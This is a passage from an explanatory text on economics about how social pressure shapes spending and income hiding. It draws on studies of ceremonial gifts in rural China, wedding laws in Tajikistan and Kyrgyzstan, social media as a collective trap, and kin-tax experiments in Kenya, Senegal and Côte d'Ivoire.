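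Rao argues that development programmes that favour individual over collective action give people less reason to maintain their networks and more reason to compete, so they may weaken social cohesion and increase spending on display. Microfinance and social funds, by contrast, are meant to preserve a community's ability to act together. An official who treated all festival spending as waste might try to reduce it by encouraging households to rely on themselves. By Rao's account, that could leave poor families with less help in a bad year and a stronger reason to spend on display.

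## Ceremonial gifts in rural China: choices that depend on what everyone else gives

In villages in Guizhou, a poor province in south-west China, a family that holds a wedding or a funeral records each guest's gift in a book. The family keeps the book for years because it must repay each gift when the giver holds a ceremony. For *Peer Effects, Risk Pooling, and Status Seeking* (2012), Chen, Kanbur and Zhang photographed these books and matched them with household surveys, so they could see who gave how much to whom and what the other guests at the same ceremony gave.

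The surveys covered 18 villages in three rounds, in 2005, 2007 and 2010, with 801 to 872 households each time. The gift books came from three of the villages and ran from 2000 to 2009. Every household there kept one, and fewer than 5% had lost or damaged theirs. Many guests appeared only under nicknames, so the researchers asked neighbours to help identify them.

### The going rate for a gift

A guest who repays a gift is supposed to give the going rate, which may be more than the sum received. Everyone knows the rate because an educated villager usually records the gifts in public on the day of the ceremony.

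| Ceremony | Average gift per guest, 2000–2004 (yuan) | Average gift per guest, 2009 (yuan) | Median cost to the host, 2009 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding, groom's family | 42 | 91 | 15,066 |
| Wedding, bride's family | 42 | 68 | 7,766 |
| Coming of age | 29 | 73 | 8,154 |
| Funeral | 24 | 38 | 7,151 |

These amounts are adjusted for inflation. The average funeral gift was 83 yuan in 2008 and less than half that a year later, so some of the averages must be based on only a few ceremonies. The cost of holding ceremonies also rose steeply. A groom's family spent about three times the average annual income per person on a wedding in 1996 and about ten times in 2009. Gifts covered only a fifth of the 2009 wedding cost and less than half the cost of a coming-of-age ceremony.

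Over the three surveys, gifts and festivals rose from 8% to 17% of household spending, while food fell from 48% to 42%. The poorest households spent the largest share on gifts and festivals, and their share grew fastest. A smaller food share doesn't mean people ate less, though Chen and colleagues describe the shift as giving at the expense of basic consumption. Total consumption per person was growing by about 10% a year. After four years at that rate, households would have been spending over a quarter more on food than before, and three times as much on gifts and festivals.

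### Peers, status or insurance

Chen and colleagues considered three reasons for the rise. A household may give more because other guests do, which economists call a peer effect. It may hope that a generous gift will raise its status in the village. Or it may be pooling risk by helping others now so that they will help it later. As with festivals in India, total spending can't show which reason explains the rise.

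Comparing a household's gift with those of the other guests doesn't isolate the peer effect either. A good harvest could make them all generous at once, and if two neighbours copy each other, researchers can't tell from the data who started it. To get round this, Chen and colleagues used gifts from brides' blood relatives, who often live outside the township, where they don't share the village's harvests and have little contact with its residents. These relatives' gifts at earlier ceremonies helped set the going rate, so the researchers measured how villagers responded to the part of earlier gifts that the relatives' giving predicted. A boom across the whole region could still have affected both groups, though the mountains between them make this less of a concern.

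To measure status, they compared each household's income with the incomes of richer households in its village. To measure risk pooling, they checked whether households gave gifts to others that faced different risks. A farmer and a migrant worker can insure each other well, for example, because bad weather does not reduce factory wages. The ranges below cover three statistical methods.

| Comparison | Size of a gift | Growth in gifts over time |
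|---|---|---|
| Other guests give 1% more | 0.26% to 0.46% larger | 0.51% to 0.72% more |
| The giver is at the bottom of the village's income ranking, not the top | 14% to 57% larger, but clear with only one method | 75% to 85% more |
| Giver and recipient could insure each other | Larger between households with different incomes; no clear effect of occupation | Little sign of any effect |

Peers and status explain the growth in gifts much better than insurance does, but the test for risk pooling could miss some insurance. If neighbours helped anyone who kept giving at the going rate, whatever their occupation, a household that wanted this protection would raise its gifts whenever the others did. The analysis would then count that response as a peer effect.

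Chen and colleagues also conclude that poor families with sons give more in proportion to their income than rich ones do. Young men outnumber young women in China, so a poor family with a son has good reason to cultivate its reputation. The evidence that these families give proportionally more is weaker than the evidence for the peer effect. With some methods, gifts were larger or grew faster between households with many unmarried sons, but none of the comparisons separated poor families with sons from rich ones. The researchers also suggest that such families may be pooling risk by insuring one another against the cost of future weddings.

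#### One group's windfall

Some households near the county town received compensation when the government took their land for building projects. In 2009, 18 households received an average of about 60,000 yuan, roughly ten years' income for a typical household. Others received smaller subsidies to move out of dilapidated houses. Whether a family received a payment had little to do with its education, size or other characteristics, so the payments are a useful natural experiment.

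Households that received windfalls gave larger gifts, and other households followed. In one analysis, a 10% rise in the windfall income of the people a household gave to was associated with a rise of about 2% in those people's own gifts. Each 1% rise in their gifts raised the household's by about 0.36%, so the household gave nearly 1% more without receiving a windfall itself. In another version, which compared fellow guests, windfalls had a much weaker effect on the recipients' giving, so the size of the spillover is uncertain.

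The effect can build up as households respond to one another. If everyone raises their gifts by a share $b$ of any rise in other people's, an initial push of 1% eventually becomes

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b}\ \text{per cent}$$

The total is 1.6% with $b = 0.36$ and 3.6% with $b = 0.72$. The estimates therefore don't settle whether imitation increases an initial rise by about half or more than triples it.

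### Gift competition and well-being

Bulte, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Forced gifts*, also found in household data from rural China that the value of a household's gifts depends on the average in its community. They found that rising gift costs crowd out other spending and may reduce well-being, especially among the poor.

Bulte, Wang and Zhang (2019) explain in *In Rural China, Gift-Giving Is an Increasingly Costly Competition* that people judge a gift against what others gave, and are more likely to see the giver as a true friend if the gift is above average. When the average rises, the same 50-yuan gift is less likely to be seen as a sign of true friendship. Between 2004 and 2011, gift spending in the villages they studied grew by more than 30% a year, while incomes grew by about 20%.

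Ceremonial gifts could make a village poorer even though they eventually come back. A family receives them only when it hosts a ceremony, and it may have to give for years before then. Bulte and colleagues report that some families borrow money or donate blood plasma for cash to keep up. Guests also often bring expensive food and other goods that people wouldn't buy for themselves, so some of the gifts' value is lost.

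Low- and middle-income households that spent more on gifts reported lower well-being, while rich households showed hardly any link. This is a correlation, and bereavement could explain part of it, since a family that loses several relatives in one year will attend more funerals and feel worse. The findings also do not independently confirm those of Chen and colleagues, because Zhang worked on both projects and both used the Guizhou surveys.

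### A village that matches its own average

An invented village of ten households shows how a modeller could misread such a rise. Each household wants to give what it expects the others to give, and it normally expects last year's average. If $g$ is its gift and $m$ the amount it expects from others, its reward is

$$r(g) = -(g-m)^2$$

which is highest when $g = m$. Everyone gives 50 yuan in the first year. Then one household receives money for its land and starts giving 150 every year, whatever the others do.

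| Year | The household with land money | Each of the other nine | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 150 | 60 | 69 |
| 4 | 150 | 69 | 77 |

The modeller assumes that each household has a favourite size of gift, $\theta$, and gets a reward of $-(g-\theta)^2$ from giving a gift of size $g$. For the nine ordinary households, he estimates a $\theta$ of 50 in the second year, 60 in the third and 69 in the fourth. His model fits each year perfectly, but he wrongly reports that villagers are developing a taste for giving. The nine households have wanted to match everyone else since the start.

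Now the village agrees that everyone will give 30 in the fifth year. Each household expects the others to give 30, so it loses nothing by giving 30 itself. It will also give 30 in the sixth year, because that was the average in the fifth. The modeller, using his estimate from year 4, wrongly calculates that each of the nine will lose $(69-30)^2$, or 1,521 units of reward, and expects their gifts to return to 69 when the agreement ends.

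If a single household had cut its gift to 30 in the fourth year, it would have lost 1,521 units. The modeller is right about this case but wrong about what happens when every household gives less.

He could fix the predictions by recording what other people give and adding it to his model. But he still wouldn't know whether the households like living in a village where people give generously. Suppose that their reward also includes a term $v(m)$ for how they feel about the general level of giving:

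$$r(g) = -(g-m)^2 + v(m)$$

A household cannot change $m$ on its own, so $v(m)$ is the same whatever the household gives and does not affect its choice. The villagers' gift books would look identical whether they loved the custom or wished it would disappear, which is another failure of identification.

### What people would pay for everyone to stop

One way to learn about $v$ is to ask people to put a price on a change that affects everyone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, did this with TikTok and Instagram, which people may use partly because everyone around them does. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which involved more than 1,000 American college students.

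The researchers first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform for four weeks while other people kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those who had asked for that much or less, so a student who overstated their price risked missing an offer worth taking. They then asked how much the student would need if other participants at the university had also been asked to stop. Finally, they asked what the student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants there to stop together.

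| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need when others have also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| The same, counting students who don't use the platform | $43 | $9 |

TikTok's users need $55 to give it up, but they would on average pay $24 to be rid of it together. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude from the $55 that TikTok makes them better off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist.

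The two answers also give a rough price for being left out. Let $u$ be a student's well-being, with the student's own status first and everyone else's second:

$$u(\text{on, on}) - u(\text{off, on}) = 55$$
$$u(\text{off, off}) - u(\text{on, on}) = 24$$

Adding the two equations gives $u(\text{off, off}) - u(\text{off, on}) = 79$. An average TikTok user who has left the platform is $79 worse off over four weeks if the others stay than if they leave too. For Instagram, the difference is $53. This loss resembles the social penalty for holding a modest funeral, but it includes more than other people's disapproval, because a student who leaves alone may also miss news and invitations that nobody meant to withhold.

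The result is much clearer for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus, compared with 46% of Instagram users, so the Instagram average depends on a minority with strong feelings. But when asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Some TikTok users might welcome a month's break from the platform without wanting it to disappear permanently.

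The researchers also asked users who wanted the platforms switched off why they kept using them. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. As a check, they asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% of students wanted a world without it. Their evidence comes from students, who may be unusually sensitive to what their friends are doing.

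#### Putting the question to a village

A researcher could ask villagers in Guizhou the same two questions: how much they would have to be paid to stop giving while everyone else continued, and how much they would pay for the whole village to stop. But their answers would also depend on the debts recorded in their gift books. A family that has given 6,000 yuan over eight years and expects its son to marry next spring will want a large payment before it agrees to end the custom, even if it wishes the custom had never existed. A family that held its wedding last year owes gifts to dozens of people and might pay to end the custom even if it enjoys giving.

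These debts roughly cancel out across the village, because whatever one family owes is owed to another. The average answer would therefore be better evidence about $v$ than any single family's, provided that the researcher asked everyone in the network and a yuan mattered about equally to all of them. Alternatively, the researcher could specify in the question that people would first settle what they owe.

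### Official limits on ceremonies and bride prices

Several governments have concluded that families are trapped, and have used law or persuasion to limit ceremonies. China has mainly targeted lavish ceremonies and the bride price, the money or goods that a groom's family gives to the bride's.

In 2022, the central authorities proposed a campaign against high bride prices and lavish rural weddings, according to China Daily's *Rural China pushes for 'zero bride price'* (2025). Since February 2024, a Supreme People's Court interpretation has prohibited demanding money or possessions in the name of marriage. Caixin Global's *China intensifies crackdown on excessive bride prices* (2026) reports that the court restated the rule in March 2026, and that rural wedding customs featured in the government's main annual policy document for the sixth year running.

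Local officials decide much of what happens in practice. Some reward couples who marry with a low bride price or none by offering free banquet venues or priority in recruitment. In May 2025, Gansu province told its counties to set bride price guidelines based on rural incomes, aiming to lower prices significantly by the end of 2026 (Sixth Tone, 2025). In Shicheng, a county outside Gansu, almost a third of the 361 couples who married in one half-year reportedly paid no bride price (Sixth Tone, 2025).

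Officials in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, claim some of the largest effects. *移风易俗沁民心 文明新风满筑城* (杨, 2025), published in the city's Communist Party newspaper, reports that over 99% of rural funerals there now finish within three days, that residents spend 2,000 to 30,000 yuan less on gifts each year, and that over 98% of residents are satisfied with the campaign. In one nearby town, more than 200 officials and respected elders formed teams to visit their relatives and talk them out of large ceremonies. The same newspaper, 贵阳日报 (2025), credits the teams with a 40% fall in the average cost of banquets. It quotes a villager who cut his father's funeral from seven days to three and saved more than 30,000 yuan.

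These figures come from the people who run the campaign and include no comparison with places without one. The satisfaction figure is especially hard to interpret, since few villagers would want to complain to an official who is also a cousin. There is no good national record of bride prices to check such claims against. The agriculture ministry only recently designed a regular survey of them, according to the September 2025 newspaper article *遏制农村高额彩礼，该如何发力？*. In February 2026 the state news agency, 新华社, claimed only that the rise in bride prices had been curbed in some areas (*为爱情减负,给幸福加码*).

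#### Tajikistan's wedding law

Tajikistan has gone further with a law that President Emomali Rahmon introduced in 2007. It caps most celebrations at 150 guests and limits weddings to two events of three hours each, with four cars in the procession. Only relatives may attend a birthday party. The Library of Congress's *Tajikistan* (2018) adds that government employees can lose their jobs if they or their family members break the law.

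In 2025 the courts fined 1,268 people a total of nearly 11 million somoni for breaking this law, according to Asia-Plus' *More than 1,200 people fined last year for violating the law* (2026). Thompson's *Tajik government finds that being party pooper is profitable* (2026) describes a man fined 117,000 somoni, about three years' average salary, for livestreaming a birthday meal with friends in his own café. The livestream had about 1,500 views. The interior ministry defended the fine by saying that such displays could lead to imitation, so it evidently believes in peer effects.

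Aldashev and Danzer (2026), in *Regulating Ceremonial Spending*, measured the law's effects in its first years. They used household surveys from 2007, 2009 and 2011 to compare spending on weddings with spending on other celebrations. They also compared places with and without a police station, because the police count the guests.

In neighbouring Kyrgyzstan, parliament rejected a national law, but two districts, Uzgen and Nookat, adopted their own limits in 2011 and 2012. The Uzgen rules allow fines, but the penalty people seem to fear is a boycott, in which neighbours refuse to attend the offending family's next celebration.

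| Rule and group | Estimated change in spending |
|---|---|
| Tajik law, all weddings | −13% |
| Tajik law, weddings in places with a police station | −20% |
| Tajik law, weddings in places without one | No clear change |
| Kyrgyz local limits, all households | −64% |
| Kyrgyz local limits, households with high trust in others | −85% |
| Kyrgyz local limits, households with low trust in others | No clear change |

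The Tajik government says the average wedding cost fell by about two thirds between 2007 and 2012. Aldashev and Danzer found a much smaller effect, and the 13% figure is only borderline statistically significant. Some families seem to have paid bribes or found other ways to impress. When the law limited the number of cars, some grooms replaced old Russian cars with rented stretch limousines, and the average value of imported cars rose by 70% to 100%.

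The Kyrgyz estimate is large but weakly supported, since it rests on two districts and one year of data from before the limits. The sample also includes households that held no celebration in a given year, so the 64% may reflect both cheaper celebrations and fewer of them. Aldashev and Danzer themselves advise caution.

### What a household's compliance can reveal

Aldashev and Danzer do not try to establish whether people welcomed these limits. Ready compliance would not show that people cared little for lavish weddings, and the invented funeral example shows why. Its numbers can be applied to two households planning a wedding, with the added assumption that the government introduces a fine that is as bad for either of them as losing 5 units of reward.

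| | Wants a lavish wedding | Fears the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward difference (lavish minus modest) | +2 | −1 |
| Social cost of a modest wedding | 0 | 3 |
| Chooses lavish before the ban | 88% | 88% |
| Chooses lavish when the fine begins | 5% | 5% |
| Chooses lavish if the ban ends after neighbours have stopped expecting it | 88% | 27% |

Both households comply equally with the ban, but the first loses something it values, while the second escapes an expense it never wanted once the neighbours stop expecting a lavish wedding. Their choices differ only after the ban ends, and only if the ban has changed what the neighbours expect.

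A household of the second kind might even be grateful for the rule as an excuse. 郑 and 周 (2020), in *农村人情治理中的行政嵌入与规则融合*, found something like this in a Chongqing village where officials cracked down on banquets. Villagers obeyed the official rule selectively and used it to ease the conflict with their gift obligations. In Tajikistan, the anthropologist Elena Borisova, whom Thompson quotes, found that people generally agreed with the government's criticism of ostentatious weddings but complained that the trouble the law caused them outweighed the money it saved. A record of fines would not show either reaction.

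In Kyrgyzstan the penalty itself is social. Families risked their neighbours' contempt for spending too little before the limits, and a boycott for spending too much afterwards. A modeller who left out both penalties would conclude that the villagers had come to prefer spending less. High-trust households cut their spending most, and Aldashev and Danzer suggest that they may have accepted the new norm as their own or may have had the most to lose from being excluded. The spending data fit both explanations, but only the first would be a change in what these households want.

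Behaviour after enforcement weakens is better evidence, but it can still mislead. China banned the exchange of property connected with forced marriage in 1950, and The China Project reports that bride prices returned in the Reform Era, the decades of market reform that began in the late 1970s. The East is Read's *Bride Price and China's Young Male Migrants* attributes the rise in prices since the 1980s to a shortage of women, the cost of weddings and housing, and young women leaving for richer regions. The return of bride prices therefore may not show that families had wanted them all along. As with dowry, a family could wish the custom gone and still have to match other families' offers.

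## Hidden income in Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire: what people choose when relatives cannot see

An experiment can change the audience without changing anything else, unlike a legal limit on weddings. If the experimenter decides at random whose choices other people will see, the watched and unwatched groups should want much the same things on average. Any difference between their choices, beyond chance, must come from being watched. In the invented funeral example, that was the difference between 88% and 27%.

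In many places, relatives and neighbours expect a share of any income they know about. A kin tax is the share of visible income that a person expects them to claim, excluding whatever she would gladly give anyway. An experimenter can detect the tax by checking whether people will give up some income to hide the rest. Behaviour alone cannot establish what anyone wants, so the test must assume that being observed changes the consequences of a choice but not how much the person values money or dislikes risk.

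### Hiding 100 shillings

Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, ran such a test with 2,145 adults in 26 villages in western Kenya. These villagers were used to requests for money. In the previous three months, 90% of their households had given to a local fundraising drive, and 42% of them had been asked for a gift or loan.

Each participant received either 80 or 180 Kenyan shillings in coins and divided them between two cups. Money in the savings cup was safe, while a coin flip either multiplied the money in the business cup by five or lost it all. Everyone knew that half the participants had received the larger sum, but not which half. Participants earned 240 shillings on average, about 8% of the average monthly wage among those with paid jobs.

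Jakiela and Ozier randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the private condition, the other villagers learned nothing about her choices. In the public condition, she had to announce at the end how much she had put in the business cup and whether she had won. In the third condition, she had to make the same announcement unless she paid a fee, set at random between 10 and 60 shillings.

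Nobody announced what was in the savings cup, so a woman with 180 shillings who invested 80 or less could pass for someone who had received only 80, and the other 100 stayed hidden. If she invested 90, everyone would know that she had received the larger sum. Pressure to share should therefore push people with 180 shillings to invest 80 or less when others can see. It should have almost no effect on how much people with 80 shillings invest, because they have no extra money to hide.

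| | Private | Public | Public unless they paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with 180 shillings who invested 80 or less | 38% | 47% | 48% |
| Men with 180 shillings who invested 80 or less | 50% | 45% | 49% |
| Average investment by women with 180 shillings | 96 | 91 | 91 |
| Average investment by women with 80 shillings | 40 | 41 | 42 |

Women with the larger sum were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less when others could see, a statistically significant difference. Women with the smaller sum invested about the same in all three conditions, which is good evidence that the audience did not simply make women cautious.

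The effect was much larger for women who had close relatives at the session, such as a parent, an in-law or a sister. Being seen made these women 42 percentage points more likely to stay at or below 80. For other women the estimate was 7 points, and statistically unclear. Relatives who lived in the village but did not attend made no clear difference.

The 42-point figure calls for some caution because the experiment did not randomly assign relatives to sessions. In private, women with relatives present were about 25 points less likely than other women to invest 80 or less, while in public the gap between the two groups was only about 10 points. Much of the large response to the audience among women with relatives present therefore comes from their greater willingness to invest more than 80 in private.

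Men with the larger sum did not clearly respond to the audience. They may face less pressure, or hiding cash may be less useful to them if they spend more of it where others can see. Jakiela and Ozier also consider that the men may not have realised that investing 80 or less would hide anything.

### Mistaking the audience for a fear of risk

Suppose a woman with 180 shillings would invest 120 in private but invests 80 in public. A modeller who sees only the public choice, and leaves out the audience, has to explain it by her attitude to risk. He assumes constant relative risk aversion, a standard model in which the value of ending up with $x$ shillings is

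$$v(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, she cares only about her average earnings. The higher $\rho$ is, the more of that average she will give up for safety. When she invests $b$, she ends up with $180-b$ if she loses and $180+4b$ if she wins, each half the time. At the best $b$, one more shilling in the business cup would gain her as much value when she wins as it would cost her when she loses. This gives the first-order condition:

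$$4\,(180+4b)^{-\rho} = (180-b)^{-\rho}$$

Solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{180+4b}{180-b}\right)}$$

| | Invests 120 | Invests 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends up with, if she loses | 60 | 100 |
| Ends up with, if she wins | 660 | 500 |
| Average | 360 | 300 |
| Value of $\rho$ that makes this her best choice | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The modeller infers a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.86 from her public choice, but her private choice implies 0.58, so he will mispredict choices that nobody else sees. If someone offered to buy her private ticket, which paid 100 or 500 shillings with equal probability, he would expect her to sell it for 234 shillings, but she would want at least 256.

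Investing 80 shillings instead of 120 lowers her expected income by 60 shillings, but it also reduces her risk. With $\rho$ at 0.58 and no tax, investing 120 is worth as much to her as receiving 266 shillings for certain, and investing 80 is worth as much as receiving 256. Hiding the money therefore costs her about 10 shillings rather than 60.

That is worthwhile only if the kin tax is fairly high. Let $\tau$ be the share that others will claim of whatever they can see. If she invests 120, everything is visible, so she keeps $60(1-\tau)$ when she loses and $660(1-\tau)$ when she wins. If she invests 80, she keeps all 100 when she loses and $500-400\tau$ when she wins. Investing 80 becomes better for her once $\tau$ passes about 8%. A woman who would have invested 100 in private would switch at about 2%, because she has to change her investment less.

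The number of women who switch therefore depends on both the kin tax and how many were already close to 80, so Jakiela and Ozier estimated the tax and attitudes to risk together. They used the private choices to estimate how attitudes to risk vary, and then used the shift in investments under observation to estimate the tax. People's decisions about the fee provide a second source of evidence.

Ignoring the audience causes only a small error on average. Women invested an average of 96 shillings without an audience and 91 with one, which the formula above converts to values of 0.73 and 0.77. The errors are large for the women who changed their choice to hide money, so a modeller could estimate the village's average attitude to risk quite well and still be wrong about the people under the most pressure.

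### What people paid to hide

The estimated kin tax for women is a little over 4%. When Jakiela and Ozier allowed it to depend on who was at the session, they estimated 8.0% for women with close relatives present and 4.3% for other women. The 8.0% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2% to 14%, so the data do not firmly establish that having relatives present doubles the tax. The estimate for men is between 2% and 3% and is only borderline significant.

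Of the 627 people who had to make an announcement unless they paid, and who had enough money left, 30% paid. They paid 29 shillings on average, or 15% of their earnings. Men and women responded similarly to the price, which makes it less likely that men feel no pressure at all.

Paying 15% to avoid a 4% tax may seem odd, since in the model someone with 300 shillings of visible earnings and a 4% tax should pay no more than 12 shillings to avoid it. The model gives everyone of the same sex the same tax rate, or at most two rates, and treats decisions to pay more than it predicts as random variation. But a minority of people under very heavy pressure from relatives could produce the same pattern.

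Later evidence from Kenya favours that explanation. In *Kinship Taxation as an Impediment to Growth*, Squires (2024) ran an experiment with 361 entrepreneurs and found that a third faced enough pressure from relatives to distort their business decisions. About 30% faced a kinship tax of 50%, according to other economists' summary of his results. Squires also found that men faced a higher tax than women, so the weak results for men in the earlier experiment may not apply to Kenyan men in general.

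Even a modest kin tax can discourage people from starting a business, because relatives may see the takings but not the costs. Jakiela and Ozier simulated the choices of women with the risk attitudes they had estimated. Averaged over a range of possible returns, 60% of the women started a business without a kin tax, and 44% did with a tax of 8%. A modeller who saw only the 44% and did not know about the tax would probably conclude that the women were afraid of risk or had little interest in business.

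#### What happened to the hidden money

The Kenyan experiment ended when people collected their earnings, so it could not show whether relatives later got any of the hidden money. Boltz, Marazyan and Villar (2016), in *Income Hiding and Informal Redistribution*, followed 797 people in poor districts near Dakar, Senegal, for a week after a similar experiment. They chose households and participants at random because they thought the Kenyan study's reliance on volunteers might have skewed its results.

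The participants chose between receiving 9,000 francs in front of the others and paying to receive most of the money in private. About 65% preferred privacy, and on average they would give up 14% of the hidden sum to get it. A lottery decided whether each person's choice took effect. Some people received only 1,000 francs whatever they had chosen, so a small public payment did not reveal that the recipient was hiding more.

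Among people who wanted to hide money, those who were able to gave relatives a 27% smaller share of their winnings than those who received everything in public. They spent more on health care and personal items such as clothes. The published version of *Income hiding and informal redistribution* reports a 26% reduction and estimates a tax of about 9%.

This supports the idea that visibility makes people give more than they want to. But these people still gave relatives almost three quarters as much when most of the money was hidden. It would therefore also be a mistake to model all giving to relatives as a tax, since some of it is probably generosity, or a sense of duty that does not depend on being seen.

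### Blocked savings in two cashew factories

Experiments with windfalls cannot show whether people also work less because relatives will claim part of their pay. Carranza, Donald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Social Tax* with 474 factory workers in Côte d'Ivoire, all but ten of them women. The workers peeled cashew nuts, and the factory paid them in cash twice a month according to how much they had peeled.

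The workers gave between 25% and 35% of their income to people outside their households. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that someone who earned more by working harder would be asked for help more often, and 80% expected disapproval for refusing to share. But a worker could refuse without much trouble if people believed she had no cash.

Carranza and colleagues offered workers a savings account that would put them in that position. A worker who accepted chose a threshold at least as high as her usual earnings. The factory paid her in cash up to the threshold and put anything above it into the account, where she could not withdraw it for several months.

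Protecting only the extra earnings made the result easier to interpret. If workers could also have hidden their existing wages, some might have felt richer and worked less, even though each hour now brought them more. The restriction also left relatives able to ask for as much cash as before.

In the first experiment, a lottery decided which of 354 workers would be offered a private account, and 43% of those offered one accepted. Earnings among everyone offered an account, including those who declined, rose by 9.4% relative to the others, equivalent to about three quarters of an extra working day every two weeks. Attendance rose by 6.5%, though this was only borderline significant.

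Before the offer, however, the workers who received it had been earning about 165 francs a day less than the others. The estimated gain is 162 francs, so they may partly have been catching up. But the two groups' earnings had followed similar trends before the offer, and the estimate hardly changed when Carranza and colleagues left out the batch of workers that caused most of the gap. When they used only earnings from the period when the accounts were open, and adjusted for earlier earnings, the gain fell to between 114 and 125 francs, or about 7%. The gain is probably real but may be smaller than 162 francs.

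#### Private accounts and visible ones

The first experiment could not show why the accounts raised earnings, since any locked account might help people save. So Carranza and colleagues ran a second experiment with 317 workers, some of whom had taken part in the first. They offered everyone a blocked account for three months but randomly varied who would know about it. Half the workers were offered a private account. The others could have an account only if they let the bank send two text messages to people they knew. The second message would report how much the worker had saved and that she could withdraw it the following week.

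| | Private account | Visible account |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who accepted | 60% | 14% |
| Main difference in earnings | 8.8% higher | Comparison group |

Both accounts locked money away in the same way, but few workers wanted the one their relatives and friends would know about. When shown a list of possible reasons, 96% of those who declined the visible account chose the requests they would get from people outside the home. Only 42% had mentioned such pressure before seeing the list. Most of the others gave no informative answer or said they did not want any blocked account.

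The accounts also raised earnings mainly among workers who had reported more pressure beforehand. Workers who often gave money to others earned about 15% more when offered a private account, but there was no clear gain among those who gave less often.

Carranza and colleagues call this evidence for the mechanism "suggestive" for several reasons. The visible account did more than remove privacy, since a message giving the date and the amount might attract more requests than an ordinary payday does. Few workers accepted the visible account, so the experiment mostly compares people who had an account with people who did not. The 8.8% is also only borderline significant. The experiment did not assign pressure at random, so workers who reported more of it may have differed in other ways. The researchers conclude that pressure to share is probably necessary to explain the results, but that other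 benefits of the accounts may have added to the gain in earnings.

### Other reasons to want a private account

Weak self-control doesn't seem to explain why people preferred the hidden account. People who don't trust themselves with cash should have wanted the visible account almost as much, since it locked up their money just as well. Carranza and colleagues also surprised 92 account holders with a chance to take one pay period's savings in cash. People with weak self-control should find this offer most tempting on the day the money is due. But 94% of those asked on payday left the money in the account, compared with 86% of those asked four days earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what weak self-control would produce.

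Workers' earnings were within 10% of the threshold in only 7.5% of pay periods, and those who passed it did so by 31% on average. This suggests that the accounts did not motivate workers by giving them a target, since many would then have slowed down once they reached it.

Some people might simply dislike others knowing about their finances. To check this, the researchers offered workers who had already used a private account 1,000 francs, about three hours' pay, to let the bank tell their contacts about it months after the money had become available, and 88% agreed. Saving itself was evidently not embarrassing. The workers could truthfully say that the old savings were gone, but they could not have said that about money due the following week.

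In Kenya, participants who disliked public speaking could ask a member of the research team to make the announcement for them. Jakiela and Ozier also included a general dislike of attention in their model and estimated it to be close to zero for women.

#### Husbands and wives

It is harder to rule out that workers were hiding money from their spouses. In Côte d'Ivoire, the private accounts raised earnings by about 7% among women with a partner and 9% among single women, so hiding money from a partner cannot be the whole explanation. But 46% of the workers who declined the visible account said their spouse might contribute less to household expenses if he knew about the savings.

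The Kenyan evidence on whether women were hiding money from their husbands or from other relatives is weak. Jakiela and Ozier found no statistically clear difference between women whose husbands were present and other women, and concluded that women were hiding money from relatives rather than husbands. But being seen made women with a husband present 20 percentage points more likely to stay at or below 80 shillings, and other women only 10 points more likely. Few husbands attended, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

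*Hidden income and its impact on expenditure patterns in Uganda* (Arslan, Gregg and Stringer, 2024) found that 99% of participants in rural Uganda would pay something to hide income from their spouse. On average, they would give up 49% of the money on offer.

Some people, though, want their income to be seen. In *Show You the Money?*, Hoel, Jain and Singh (2026) found that among low-income couples in urban Kenya, 36% of wives and 26% of husbands would sacrifice income to hide their earnings, while 20% of wives and 31% of husbands would pay to reveal them. A modeller who assumed that people always prefer to hide their income would be wrong about the second group. Varying the audience is still useful because it shows both the direction and the size of the effect.

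### One response, two very different taxes

The 9.4% rise in earnings is not itself a tax rate. A small tax could cause it if workers respond strongly to pay, and so could a large tax if they respond weakly. Economists measure the response by the elasticity of labour supply, which is roughly the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay per unit of work rises by 1%. If the accounts removed the tax on extra earnings completely, and $\zeta$ is the elasticity, the original tax $\tau$ satisfies

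$$1-\tau = \left(\frac{1}{1.094}\right)^{1/\zeta}$$

With an elasticity of 1, the right-hand side is about 0.91, so the tax is 9%. With an elasticity of 0.18, it is about 0.61, so the tax is 39%. The ranges below also allow for the possibility that relatives still claimed up to 5% of the protected money.

| Assumed elasticity | Basis | Tax on the average worker | Tax on workers who accept an account |
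|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | An experiment with day labourers in Malawi, adjusted | 39% to 42% | 65% to 67% |
| 0.98 | Changes to the cashew workers' own rates of pay, adjusted | 9% to 13% | 18% to 22% |

The second elasticity comes from the right workers but was only partly measured. For six days, Carranza and colleagues randomly varied how much each worker earned per kilo. Workers learned their rate only after arriving, so the test measured its effect on effort but not on attendance. The elasticity of effort was about 0.17. The researchers then scaled this up almost sixfold, assuming that attendance and effort respond to pay in the same proportions as they had responded to the accounts. They consider the result only suggestive.

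The abstract of an earlier version of the paper by Carranza and colleagues gave a tax of 9% to 14%, but the published abstract gives no rate. Leaving out the rate is sensible because the experiment mainly determines a combination of the tax and the elasticity. The Boltzmann formula has a similar ambiguity between $\beta$ and the reward difference.

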